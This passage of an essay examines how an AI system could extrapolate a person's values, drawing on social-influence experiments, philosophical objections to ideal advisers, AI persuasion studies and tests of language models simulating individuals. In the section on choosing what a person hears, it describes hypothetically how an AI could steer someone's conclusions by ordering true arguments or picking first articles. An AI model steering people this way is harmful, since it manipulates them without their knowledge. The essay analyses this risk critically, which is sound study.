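The last mechanism works across a population. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The study is often called Music Lab. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds all started with no downloads and had the same songs and the same kind of audience.

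Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and they made success harder to predict. The best songs, as judged by visitors who could not see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 among those visitors but came first in one world and 40th in another.

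The counts seem to have worked much like the urn, by changing what people paid attention to. Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. People who listened to everything might therefore have agreed much more, which is mildly reassuring. Salganik and Watts (2008) also ran a version that secretly inverted the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

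Forming a political opinion is somewhat closer to adopting a value than downloading a song is. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy et al., 2019) used the same design with more than 4,500 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers chose new issues that people did not yet associate with either party. Participants in some groups gave their opinions independently, while those in other groups could see which party's supporters had so far been more in favour.

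Seeing this information widened the gap between the parties, but which party supported a position depended on what the first few participants in a group had said. On the same issue, Democrats could end up in favour and Republicans against in one group, and the reverse in another. Macy and colleagues suggest that the parties could have taken each other's positions on some of the issues that now deeply divide them. The experiment doesn't establish this for old disputes such as abortion, where people have personal and religious reasons that predate any survey. But it shows that similar groups of people can link the same opinion to opposite parties, and party supporters may then find it hard to change their minds.

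CEV's "grown up farther together" clause would bring such influences into the extrapolation. Yudkowsky had good reasons to include it, because people form many of their values through contact with others, who can also point out mistakes that a person alone would miss. But the clause weakens his suggestion that a population may be predictable even when its members are not.

That suggestion works best when the accidents that affect different people are independent. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to settle a question, the share in favour will almost always be between 45% and 55%. Suppose instead that the population starts with one person in favour and one against, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen earlier person, which is the Pólya urn again. After 1,000 newcomers, the share in favour is equally likely to be almost anything from 0% to 100%, and adding more people doesn't make it more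 predictable.

Real people also use their own judgement, and the success of the best songs suggests that this limits how far a population can drift. Still, agreement within a group can be misleading. In one of the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid for listening. Bids within each group became more alike over nine rounds, but groups that started with a suggested price of $1 stayed well above those that started with 10 cents. Similarly, a system that modelled humanity growing up together in a single run could produce wide agreement on some question, even though a second run would have produced agreement on the opposite answer.

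## Choosing the idealised self and the procedure

Suppose a system could protect Fred from all these influences, so that any given extrapolation procedure led him to the same values every time. Those values would still depend on which procedure the system used. One might put him in a quiet library for fifty years, while another might have him live as a farmer, a soldier and a father. Even if both were repeatable, they could lead him to different values, and someone would have to choose between them.

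Philosophers raised this problem before CEV, in the mid-1990s, against ideal-adviser accounts of a person's good, such as Railton's. They asked whether a single adviser could know enough to compare all the lives open to a person, and whether that adviser would still be enough like the person to speak for them.

### One adviser for many lives

Philosophers also call these full-information accounts, because the adviser has to know what each of the person's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is "unworkable".

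He starts from the claims that people can properly evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Fred's adviser has to compare a life of constant travel with a life in a remote village that nobody ever leaves. Part of village life is not knowing what one is missing. An adviser who has already travelled the world can't have that experience, and one who starts in the village may spend his travels homesick. The adviser's verdict could depend on which life he tried first, and if he had to compare ten lives, he could try them in more than 3.6 million orders.

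Someone comparing ice creams can rinse her mouth between flavours. The equivalent for an adviser comparing lives is to erase his memory after each one, which stops earlier lives from influencing how he experiences later ones. At the end, he gets all the memories back and compares the lives.

Sobel objects that the adviser still has to compare the lives from some particular point of view, and remembering a life from there may be very different from living it. Suppose one of the lives was deeply religious and another cheerfully atheist. An adviser with both sets of memories might recall that prayer once moved him, but now feel only the boredom of the long services. So erasing his memories has moved the bias from the experience to the comparison. Sobel also argues that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to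 Fred to advise him could do so.

Sobel has two further objections that don't depend on memory. First, even a fully informed person's outlook changes over time, so Fred has a different adviser for each moment, and these advisers may disagree. Picking one moment seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing their wishes against each other. Second, an adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might decide that Fred, with his ordinary limits, would be better off dead, as people sometimes think about living with severe brain damage.

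The last objection is the easiest to answer. The adviser is horrified by the contrast between Fred's life and his own, but Fred will never experience that contrast. An adviser who knows how Fred's life feels to Fred can disregard the contrast, and Railton's account already requires the adviser to set aside what he would want for himself.

The argument about memory is harder to answer. One could deny that the adviser has to live the lives. If he could work out exactly how Fred would feel in each of them, they wouldn't need an order. But knowing how each life feels wouldn't tell him how much religious devotion is worth compared with the excitement of travel. Another option is to replace the adviser with several versions of Fred, each of whom has lived one life, and let them vote. But none of them could compare all the lives, and the result would depend on who got a vote.

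*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a more radical answer, which is to stop ranking lives from outside. On this view, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. This makes an all-knowing adviser less important, but it seems to favour any life that makes Fred easy to please. It also covers only Fred's own well-being, whereas an AI system trying to act on his values would also need to know what he would want for other people and for animals.

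### Experiences that change the judge

Travelling or living in a village might also change what Fred cares about. The philosopher Connie Rosati made two arguments about such changes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) describes in a review.

Her first argument is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Take someone who freely tells her friends their faults. To know everything about this way of living, her adviser needs the empathy to understand how uncomfortable it makes her friends. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the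 Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of an ideal adviser may be incoherent. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to suppress, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change personality so completely that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them.

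L. A. Paul later applied a related idea to ordinary decisions in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they most care about. Her most familiar example is having a child. In another, a person's friends have become vampires and say they love it. They are better informed than the person, but becoming vampires has changed what they love, so their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether the person should join them.

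An ideal adviser is in the same position as the vampires. A version of Fred who has raised children knows something that the childless Fred does not, but he acquired new priorities along with that knowledge. A system that consults only the father may be consulting someone whose values Fred doesn't share, but consulting only the childless Fred leaves out information. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. That may help someone deciding whether to have children, but it gives an extrapolator no way to decide which version to believe.

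Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown an ideal adviser to be impossible, only that imagining one leads to difficult problems. He also points out that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and might not apply to one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. This is a good reply for ordinary human advisers, but it helps less when a powerful AI system could extend what Fred is capable of knowing, because someone then has to decide how far.

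Beaulieu (1997) answers another of Rosati's objections in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati says that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, for example, she has a reason of her own to listen to the empathetic adviser. But this reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal, or if she admires both kindness and brutal honesty.

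These objections are more serious for a definition of what is good for someone than for a practical method of finding out. A definition should not give arbitrary verdicts, but a method can be worth using if it is better than asking Fred today. Still, if Fred as a father and Fred without children disagree about something important, even a practical method needs a rule for how much weight to give each.

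### Fixing the procedure without asking the person

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith explains why choosing an idealised self and a procedure is so difficult by comparing people with an imagined robot. The robot's goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program, so engineers could make the robot much smarter and check that the goal stayed the same. People's values aren't written down in any such place, and if the outcome of idealisation is what makes something valuable for a person, there is nothing else to check the outcome against.

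Yet some procedures are obviously wrong. Enough rewiring of someone's brain could produce a person who wants to eat as many bricks as possible. Carlsmith finds problems with three ways of separating good procedures from bad ones: without reference to the person's attitudes, by the attitudes they actually have, or by the attitudes they would have after idealisation.

Giving the person full information is the best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, whatever their attitudes. It corrects factual mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. But Carlsmith says that basically only one of his eight examples of idealisation fits this pattern. The others involve something more, such as deciding which of two conflicting intuitions to keep or whether to disown a cruel desire.

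A better reason to choose full information is that a person who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this but worries about what such a person would be like. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz and thinks it probably isn't conscious. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has simply become alien to him.

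Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to put down their dog Fido should consult a vastly more intelligent version of Fido. If that seems absurd, it isn't obvious why consulting an idealised version of a person is different. One possible difference is that people can seek out information, understand why it might matter and sometimes approve of how it changes them. This would justify listening to a somewhat better-informed version of a person, but it becomes a weaker reason as the changes go beyond what that person can understand.

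Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved. If knowing some of the facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake, Carlsmith argues, neither can knowing all of them. Reflective equilibrium, for example, requires a balance between simple principles and intuitions about cases. Suppose moral theory A scores 9 out of 10 for simplicity and 5 for fit with a person's intuitions, while theory B scores 6 and 7. With a weight *s* on simplicity and 1 − *s* on fit, the totals are:

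A: 9*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 + 4*s*

B: 6*s* + 7(1 − *s*) = 7 − *s*

Theory A wins if *s* is above 0.4, and B wins if it is below. Two people who know the same facts and agree on every score could therefore adopt different theories because one sets *s* at 0.3 and the other at 0.5.

One possible answer, which Carlsmith credits to Nick Beckstead, is to use whatever standards of reasoning work in fields such as physics and mathematics, where there are right answers. But simplicity, for example, is a useful standard in physics because the truth there is often simple, and that reason doesn't apply to value if there is no independent truth about it. The same difficulty affects more elaborate proposals in which many copies of a person argue, bet and vote, because someone has to choose the voting rules.

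*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says that the usual conditions for idealisation are themselves meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences). These conditions include full information, rational reflection, enough time and freedom from pressure. Some people may feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Requiring a "calm mood", as Arneson does, rules out these people's view from the start.

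### Using the person's own attitudes

If every procedure depends on somebody's meta-preferences, it seems natural to use those of the person whose values are being extrapolated. CEV's "more the people we wished we were" clause does this in part. Fred would then choose between a calm mood and a passionate one.

Fred may not have a settled view about this, however. According to Franklin and colleagues, people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their social environment and how someone presents the issue. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who is trying to work out his values by setting up a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views debate and vote. The sort of parliament he sets up might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or which books he read and in what order. We could ask Bob which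 of these situations best represents how he wants to decide, but his answer might also vary with the same factors.

Nobody has run this experiment on Bob or anyone like him. The studies of mood give little reason to think his breakfast would matter. The order in which he reads his books is more likely to matter, because order has had clearer effects on judgement than mood has, and because one book can affect how a person understands the next.

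Carlsmith points out that it takes a good deal of interpretation to say that Bob already has an implicit plan for working out his values and that his varying answers are just noise. What Bob would do in each situation doesn't show which of his choices express a plan and which are mistakes. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that supports him. Without assumptions about how people ought to behave, an observer can't work out both how rational someone is and what they prefer by watching them. For example, someone who always picks what they like best makes the same choices as someone with exactly opposite tastes who always picks what they like least. The observer can reasonably dismiss the second explanation, but only by assuming something they can't learn from the choices.

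Even if Bob's meta-preferences were clear, it is not obvious why they should override his other preferences. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. Although most people would side with the wish, Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Suppose Fred loves his family intensely but also has a vague wish, picked up from a book on Stoicism, to be less attached to people. It would be odd to extrapolate him into someone who barely misses his children. But if strength matters, the result depends on how and when the system measures it, since Fred's wish may be stronger just after he has read the book.

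People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". Someone might want to become more generous through practice and argument, but object to subliminal messages that would make them equally generous. These preferences can rule out many procedures that a person would see as manipulation. They are less useful for choosing among the remaining procedures, such as different reading lists or different orders for the same list.

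Finally, Carlsmith thinks people can be mistaken about the right procedure, which would be impossible if their present attitudes determined it. Some people would choose to lock in their beliefs early and would never become well informed. Others might happily agree to look at a swirling pattern that reprogrammed them. People may also reasonably start to doubt their favourite method of reflection if they learn that it would make them give up something they cherish.

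### Letting the improved person decide

It would be circular to tell the person who wants to lock in their beliefs that they wouldn't want to if they understood more. That reply appeals to an improved version of the person, but we are still deciding how to improve them. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

Some procedures would pass this test in the sense that people would approve of them afterwards. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that such approval is too easy to produce. Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. They may see this beforehand as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading the novel they would say it had shown them a better way to live. Their approval would show only that the novel had changed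 their values. Carlsmith thinks that anyone able to brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make them describe the process as "seeing the light".

He discusses a possible test for illegitimate influence, which he credits to Carl Shulman. If an orator could persuade someone of anything, that counts against being persuaded by him. But the test would also count against people's attachment to whichever town they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing. And it wouldn't rule out the novel's influence, because the novel works only through its content.

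When a group uses its current procedure to decide whether to replace it, the group may keep whichever procedure it started with, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 60 members of a 100-member club want to make decisions by simple majority and the other 40 want to require two thirds. If the club starts with simple majority, a proposal to require two thirds gets 40 votes and fails. If it starts by requiring two thirds, a proposal to switch to simple majority gets 60 votes and also fails, because it needs 67.

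Self-approval is still a useful test. If the person who emerged from a procedure regretted it, that would be a good reason to look for another. But many procedures could pass, including some terrible ones, so passing is only weak evidence that a procedure is good.

One could combine the present person's attitudes with those of the improved person, for instance by having the improved person check each step. Carlsmith says this leads to a regress. Suppose something is valuable for him if ten copies of him would want it after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another group to check the checkers. For any procedure he describes, he can describe another that seems better and might find mistakes in the first.

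This is less of a problem if extrapolation only provides evidence. A scientist can always check an instrument once more but stops when the likely error is small enough for the job. Carlsmith accepts that someone could find a procedure they trust more than their present judgement, and a series of small steps in which the self at each step approves of the next might be one. His regress applies to the view that the outcome of an ideal procedure makes things valuable. On that view, unless further checking no longer changes the answer, stopping the procedure after a thousand years rather than two thousand could change what is valuable.

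### Yudkowsky and the bird at the window

Yudkowsky saw much of this problem when he proposed CEV in 2004. He wrote that starting from different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each the best definition by its own standard, or might lead to essentially the same place. He suggested that the system could survey the possible starting and final procedures and ask what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one was obviously best. If there were several good ones, he would accept any of them, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live".

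Yudkowsky expected accidents to influence the outcome. The programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's future, but so might a bird chirping outside their window, a science fiction novel or a webcomic. He had started thinking about AI and volition when he read Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, and he joked that people could blame Egan for the next billion years. The outcome might also depend on the program's random seeds, the numbers that determine its supposedly random choices. He proposed to roll thirteen dice to set the seeds, then auction them on eBay as the dice that had decided the fate of the human species.

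He was willing to accept this partly because he saw no way to avoid influencing the future. Someone has to write the first version, and even handing the decision to humanity is a decision. He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first version, and they have little reason to if nobody knows in advance whom a particular seed will favour. If people could agree that they wanted a certain seed, the extrapolation could take that into account.

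He wanted to prevent programmers from choosing the result they liked. If the first procedure failed, he thought they should get about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a choice among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Looking through sixteen procedures for a good one would use four bits, and he strongly discouraged that. He was comfortable with a random choice among far more possibilities, since his example seeds are 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 4.3 billion.

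This is a sensible way to keep the process fair, but a fair lottery can still have very bad outcomes. Yudkowsky's acceptance depends on all the likely endpoints being good, and an endpoint isn't necessarily good because those who reach it would approve of it. Two futures might both be pleasant for humans, while animals' suffering counts for a great deal in one and for nothing in the other. Someone who cares about animals would care very much which one the bird's chirping led to.

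Yudkowsky's main protection against a bad start was to let the procedure rewrite or replace itself. The first version has to be precise enough to build and good enough to work out what procedure humanity would want instead. The replacement might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. The programmers would still have to do their best, but they wouldn't have to get everything right, because people's extrapolated wishes could correct their mistakes.

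For this to work, the first version must not make changes that later versions can't undo. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason to start from humanity's collective volition rather than giving each individual their own wish. A collective procedure could hand power to individuals, but he thought that separate individual procedures would have no way to redesign the rules between them. He had also proposed that the system's influence should depend on the balance of agreement and disagreement, which would produce something like a political compromise. While writing, he noticed that compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. He decided that such rules belonged in the first version only if they didn't make it harder to move to better ones.

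Rewriting is most useful for mistakes that can be detected using the first procedure. It can't guarantee the same endpoint from every start, because each version is chosen by the standards of the one before. In the club with 60 members in favour of simple majority, the founders' choice of rule lasts even if the members are allowed to rewrite it. If 70 members favoured simple majority, they could vote to remove the two-thirds requirement, and the club would end up with simple majority whichever rule it started with.

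## When an AI system supplies the arguments or simulates the person

An AI system could carry out any of these procedures in two ways. It could talk to the real Fred, choosing what he reads and which objections he hears, and see what he ends up wanting, but it might steer him in the process. It could also leave him alone and predict what he would conclude after fifty years in the library. That prediction might describe somebody else, and Fred couldn't object because he wouldn't be involved.

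### Choosing what a person hears

So far, chance has mostly determined which argument a person met first. A system that plans someone's reading determines this instead. Suppose it can predict that Giovanni will reject whichever of his three inconsistent beliefs he considers last. It can then control his conclusion by changing the order in which it raises the same three points, without saying anything false.

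The steering can be brief. In the earlier urn model, a system that picks only Fred's first three articles can make one side very likely to dominate his reading in the long run, even if Fred chooses everything he reads after that. Someone who checked the three articles for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Even a system that isn't designed to lead Fred to a particular conclusion has to send him some article first. His conclusion may then depend on chance, if the system shuffles the articles, or on what he is most likely to click on, a standard nobody chose for moral reasons. Franklin and colleagues describe how commercial recommender systems can start a feedback loop of this kind, which gradually changes what people prefer.

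This argument assumes that Fred could settle on more than one conclusion and that the system can foresee which path leads to which. If every argument drew him towards the same final view, the system's choices would affect only how quickly he got there. If his views changed chaotically, the system couldn't plan his whole path in advance, but it could still steer him by continuing to talk to him and adjusting as it went. Tiny nudges would be enough because each would soon have a large effect.

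Teachers and newspaper editors also choose what people hear, but a student has many teachers, and their biases partly cancel out. If a hundred million people ask the same AI system for advice, any slant it has pushes all of them the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had reached the same view independently.

### How persuasive current systems are

The best evidence on how far AI systems can shift people's views comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human persuader or an AI model, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

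The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which stances everyone would argue for, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for persuading people. Forty-three of them came back for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Extra shift produced by AI (points) |
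|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

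Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Requiring an AI system to make only true statements would therefore protect Fred from false beliefs, but it might not make the system much less persuasive.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI model or a canvasser, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

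Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the policy experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that could be zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

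These results don't show that AI can change people's values. Someone may support a policy more because they have learned what it costs, which changes their beliefs but not their values, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. The researchers also didn't test whether the conversations changed people's views on other issues. Because the persuaders argued for a stance fixed in advance, the experiments don't show that the AI could have led the same person to either of two opposite conclusions, which is the ability that matters most for extrapolation.

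Repeated conversations could change this picture, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repetition as a question for future research. If the effect faded at a steady rate, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months would mean that about 83% of it survived each month. The formula δ/(1 − *k*) then limits the total effect of equally strong conversations to about 15 points if they happen every ten months and about 74 if they happen monthly. The real monthly figure is probably much lower, because the tenth conversation about the same policy should persuade less than the first. But a plan for extrapolating someone's values might involve thousands of conversations, so one experiment with a single conversation per issue can't show how much their effects would add up.

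### Judging a path by the preferences it produced

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. They write θ*ₜ* for a person's preferences at time *t*, and τ for the whole path that the person, the world and the system follow up to a final time *T*. One of their limits, which they call reflective endorsement, accepts a way of running the system only if

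*D*(τ; θ*_T*) ≤ ε

Here *D* is the person's dissatisfaction with the path, judged by their preferences at the end of it, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. *D* is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred a readily available alternative to what happened. This includes ordinary regret, as when a man enjoys every video he watches in an evening but wishes the next day that he had called his sister.

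The problem is that the path also produces the person who judges it, as with Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists. If one reading list would make Fred devout and another would make him a contented atheist, and each Fred would be satisfied with his own path, both paths pass with *D* = 0. A system can lower *D* either by giving Fred a better path or by making him easier to satisfy.

Using Fred's initial preferences would rule out the novel, but it would also rule out moral growth that he can't yet appreciate. According to Kanwal and Tran, work by Carroll and colleagues shows that existing ways of training AI systems already involve an implicit choice between earlier and later preferences. Methods that learn from a person's demonstrations rely on early preferences, while methods that use ratings given after an interaction rely on later ones. Carroll and colleagues also considered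 a very cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences being considered. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, and that a system following the rule would probably do nothing most of the time.

Their own proposal has four other limits, two of which are relevant to steering. "Epistemic integrity" forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. This wouldn't protect Giovanni, who hears nothing false whatever order the arguments come in. "Bounded influence" limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

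Bounded influence is more promising, but whether a nudge stays within the limit depends on how long someone keeps measuring. In the earlier model with two stable endpoints, suppose Fred would have started with a weight of 0.49 on animal welfare, and the system nudges him to 0.51. The gap between the two versions of Fred is 0.02 at first and still below 0.1 after three steps, so a limit of 0.1 applied at that point would allow the nudge. After ten steps, the gap is 0.84. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the measure of dissatisfaction open, and say that each choice involves a moral judgement as well as an empirical one.

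### Predicting one person's answers

A simulation would avoid steering the real Fred, at least until someone acted on the result. The simulated Fred could also hear the same arguments for the first time in a hundred different orders, which the real Fred cannot do. The simulation is only useful if the simulated Fred responds as the real one would.

Researchers have begun to test how well language models can imitate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a large social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched only about 81% of their own answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. On the same measure, models given only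 a person's demographic details scored about 71%, so demographic information accounted for much of the accuracy.

In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test with "digital twins", models that had each been given one person's answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 studies, the twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2. This was higher than for the models given only demographic details, so the twins captured a little about how people differ from each other.

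A model's predictions can be highly accurate but only weakly correlated with people's answers. If 90% of people would divert the trolley, a model that predicts this for everyone will be right 90% of the time but fail to identify any of the other 10%. Extrapolation depends on those individual differences, because the system has to find out what Fred would want, not what people like Fred usually want. These studies also tested only predictions of what people think now. Neither project attempted the much harder task of predicting what they would think after years of argument.

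### When the model's own answers shift

A simulated person also inherits the biases of the model used to simulate them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared four language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more often than the people did. Unlike the people, they were also biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

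Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but a version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. A simulation of Fred built on an ordinary chatbot might therefore be more passive than he is, and a model trained on human choices may be a better starting point.

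Newer models still have these problems. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in more than 1.3 million trials. He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral letters such as A and B. This let him separate causes that reversing the question alone would mix together.

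With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. About 0.70 of this was a bias towards the word "no", and 0.21 was towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. But it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the statement, regardless of that answer's letter or position. Asking for more reasoning changed the biases but didn't reliably remove them.

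Much of this instability seems to come from how the models answer rather than from the judgement behind the answer. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify them, the results agreed closely with ratings on a numerical scale. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. An extrapolator could avoid many such errors by never asking its simulated people multiple-choice questions.

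Better questions won't remove the influence of irrelevant context. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made the models more likely to break moral rules. In a small Llama model, they lowered the probability of the moral choice by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant stories lowered it too, so this model may just handle irrelevant text poorly. For GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, many effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

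Bad smells have little or no detectable effect on people's moral judgements in the larger studies. A simulation of Giovanni run on the small Llama model could therefore wrongly suggest that his mood has a large effect on his judgements, because the model itself is sensitive to mood.

In a long simulation, the model also has to keep a growing record of what the simulated person has read and said, and this record can change the model's own answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models moral, safety and political questions before and after various tasks. GPT-5 changed 55% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25%. Reading long political texts, with no instruction to reconsider anything, changed 27% of Grok 4's answers to political questions and 13.5% of GPT-5's.

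Changing one's mind after a debate can be reasonable, and some answers might have changed anyway if the question had been asked again. The shifts after reading are harder to justify. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. They conclude that the general tone of the material mattered more than any specific information in it. If a simulated Fred became more conservative after a year of reading, it would be hard to know whether the books would have convinced the real Fred or whether the model had merely picked up their style.

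### Separating the person from the model

Suppose a system simulates Fred many times and gets different answers. Some of the variation may reflect real instability, because Fred himself would reach different conclusions on different paths or days. Some may come from the model's errors about Fred, such as a bias towards inaction. The rest is sampling noise, since language models normally choose each word partly at random.

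These sources can produce the same results. If 70 of 100 runs end in favour of animal rights, Fred might be undecided, or he might be firmly in favour while the model's simulation of him keeps drifting from his views. Removing the randomness doesn't help, because the system would then give the same answer every time whether or not it was right. Telling the sources apart takes a series of comparisons, some of which need real people.

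| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Same simulated person, order and wording, many runs | Sampling noise |
| Same order, but other wordings and other models | Errors that differ between set-ups |
| Different orders of the same arguments | Order effect in the simulation, including any error |
| Real people who hear the arguments in randomly assigned orders | Real order effect |
| Real people who answer the same question twice | Real instability without new arguments |

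In an invented example, simulated people hear arguments for and against giving weight to animal welfare in two different orders, with 50 runs of each. The average final weight is 0.60 in one order and 0.40 in the other, and individual runs typically differ from the average for their order by about 0.10. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.04 between the averages, so the gap of 0.20 is not sampling noise.

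The simulated gap could still be model error, so the researchers give the same arguments to 400 real people, 200 in each order, and find a gap of only 0.08. If individual answers typically vary by about 0.25, the true gap is probably between 0.03 and 0.13. The order effect is real, but the simulation more than doubles it. Running the simulation 5,000 times in each order would make its estimate ten times more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Using several models would help expose errors they don't share, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

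Even this would test the simulation only on average, and a comparison of groups misses individual changes that cancel out. We also can't observe what Fred would have concluded from the other order, because he can hear an argument for the first time only once. The nearest substitute is to give each person perhaps twenty unrelated topics, choose the order of the arguments at random for each topic, and simulate both orders in advance. If the simulation is accurate for individuals, people's actual conclusions should be closer to its predictions for the order they heard than to its predictions for the other order.

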